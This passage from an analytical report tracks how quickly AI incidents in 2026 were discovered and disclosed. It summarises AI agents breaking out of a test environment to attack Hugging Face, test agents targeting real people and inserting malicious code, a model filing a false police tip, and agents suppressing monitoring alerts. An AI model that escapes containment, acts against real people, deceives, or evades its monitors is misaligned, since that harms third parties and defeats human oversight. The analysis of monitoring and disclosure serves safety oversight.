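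Most of this timeline rests on OpenAI's own account. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis on the same day as the technical report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their review therefore covers how the agents behaved during the attack, but not the three earlier signs or how the company responded after 19 July. Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs and called OpenAI's 31 August reply insufficient because it did not include them.

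More evidence may come out in court. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and says its lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem. OpenAI replies that every major developer has found the same challenge and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Other developers will notice that the company that disclosed the most also faces a state lawsuit, although OpenAI could hardly have hidden the break-in, since the victim had already announced it.

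### UK AISI's own test

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI began a hacking test with internet access enabled and some safety filters disabled. Over the next three days, with nobody monitoring in real time, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including trying to insert malicious code into a software project.

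UK AISI discovered this on 28 July and opened an investigation within an hour, according to the news site Cyber Daily. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI cut off access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, the same day. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its *Incident Report* the next day. It is unknown when AISI told Anthropic or the people AISI's agents had targeted.

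The cyber agency's warning time was therefore minus three days, and the public's was minus ten. UK AISI told the government on the day of the discovery, faster than in any other case here with known dates. It had the advantages of being part of the government, having no competitors, and already knowing whom to call. But it was no better prepared than the companies to notice the problem while it was happening. The project's developer rejected the malicious code, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm.

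OpenAI's announcement of 21 July had already named better monitoring of internal tests as one of the lessons from the Hugging Face incident. UK AISI therefore had a public warning four days before its own test began, and one of the two models was the same. Willison (2026) wrote of the UK AISI case that "it happened again." The warning may have seemed not to apply because OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment, while UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

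Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have wrongly treated these incidents as the same kind of failure. Anthropic and Meta, for example, had accidentally connected some earlier tests to the internet. But in all the incidents, Martin told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, nobody was monitoring the agents: "You just don’t test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called UK AISI's experiment reasonable practice and its disclosure the right decision, but agreed that monitoring should have run from the start.

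The August report gave other testers enough information to check whether anyone was watching their own agents. UK AISI took longer to analyze how much of the problem lay in the model, and published its findings on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. When it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If AISI had held back its warning until the full analysis was ready, other testers would have received it 80 days later.

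### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Their warning time was roughly minus 60 days, meaning they heard from Anthropic about 60 days after the tip, though the exact dates of both are unclear. The public found out between 70 and 100 days after the tip.

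Without knowing when Anthropic discovered the tip, we can't tell whether better monitoring or calling the police sooner would have shortened the two-month delay more.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's July announcement. Anthropic therefore had reason to look for other incidents, but a review that starts with the most serious logs may take weeks to reach one of a small model filling in a web form.

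The police could hardly have known that the tip came from an AI, because it would have looked much like the many false tips people submit to police websites. Only the developer's logs linked it to a model. If a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have faced questions about a murder for two months before anyone at Anthropic could explain where the accusation came from.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

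Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

It is unknown when the companies made the discoveries or when officials first learned of them. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which should also withstand quantum computers. If this was because of what the companies had found, officials knew at least three days before the public. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according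 to The Record.

Nobody is known to have used the weaknesses in an attack, so the warning period is still open. The companies say there is no immediate threat and that the newer standards are unaffected. They plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, up to 207 days after the announcement. A bank that needs as long will be safe only if no attacker finds the same weaknesses before it finishes. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so a third group could too.

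The warning may already be too late for some people. If the weaknesses affect message encryption as well as digital signatures, an attacker who recorded private messages years ago could decrypt them once someone works out the method. New standards protect only what people send after adopting them.

Both developers told the government, although each could have left it to the other. Because there were two separate findings, officials could check one against the other before they alarmed anyone. The public part of the warning had to be vague, and people guessed at what it left out. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, while the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Network managers who don't know which algorithms are weak can only replace all the old ones faster.

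### A release that internal tests stopped

On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

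No outside tester is known to have played any part in the decision. The people who saw the results could take them to someone with the power to stop the release, a power government testers don't have. Outside events may still have influenced the decision. In August, OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident and partly because of what Astra could do.

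Also, withholding a model from release protects the public only from its use as a product. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### The cases nobody hears about

All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Case | Discovered | Government told | Those at risk told | Made public | Release or first harm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
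| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | Unknown | Unknown | Partners by 7 April | 7 April | 9 June (launch of Fable 5) | At least 63 days for partners |
| Jailbreak behind the 12 June order | Unknown | Unknown; officials knew by 12 June | Unknown | By 13 June | 9 June (launch of Fable 5); no harm known | Unknown |
| Hugging Face break-in | 19–20 July, with signs from May | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; by OpenAI, unknown | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 11 July | −9 days |
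| UK AISI's test | 28 July | 28 July | Unknown | 4 August | 25 July; no harm known | −3 days for the cyber agency |
| False police tip | Unknown | About two months after the tip | The same; the police were the target | 9 October | July | About −60 days |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Unknown | Before 5 December | 5 December, in outline | 5 December | None known | Not yet measurable |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | Unknown | No release, so no public exposure | 28 September | Planned for October; shelved | Does not apply |

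The warning time was positive for a skill that a developer found in its own model and chose to announce, and negative for agents that did something on the internet while nobody was watching. This makes sense, because a developer can delay a launch but not an event it hasn't noticed. Seven rows are far too few to show how often either happens. They also aren't independent, since they involve two developers and one government institute, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 each appear twice.

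The table also leaves out two large groups of risks. The first is weaknesses that developers find and fix within a week, which they seldom announce, so most of the quickest successes are missing. The second is failures that nobody has found. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had no similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one within days.

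Developers can catch very different shares of risks in time and still leave the same public record. Suppose 100 serious risks arise in a year. Developers catch 70 in time and announce five of those. They discover 20 too late, ten of which become public, and nobody ever finds the other ten. The public sees 15 cases, two-thirds of them late, although only 30 percent of the risks got past the developers. If developers instead caught only 20 in time, discovered 20 too late and never found the other 60, the public could still see five successes and ten late discoveries, but 80 percent of the risks would have got through.

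Searching old records can reveal some of the missing failures. After its July incident, UK AISI scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI also published how many times it ran the challenge, which few others have done. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. That rate applies only to one hard challenge with filters off, but another laboratory could repeat the test and compare results.

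Two teams searching the same records could also estimate how many incidents both had missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 incidents, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four that neither has seen. The true number would be higher if both teams used similar monitors, because they would tend to miss the same things. It would be higher still if agents had tampered with the records. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts.
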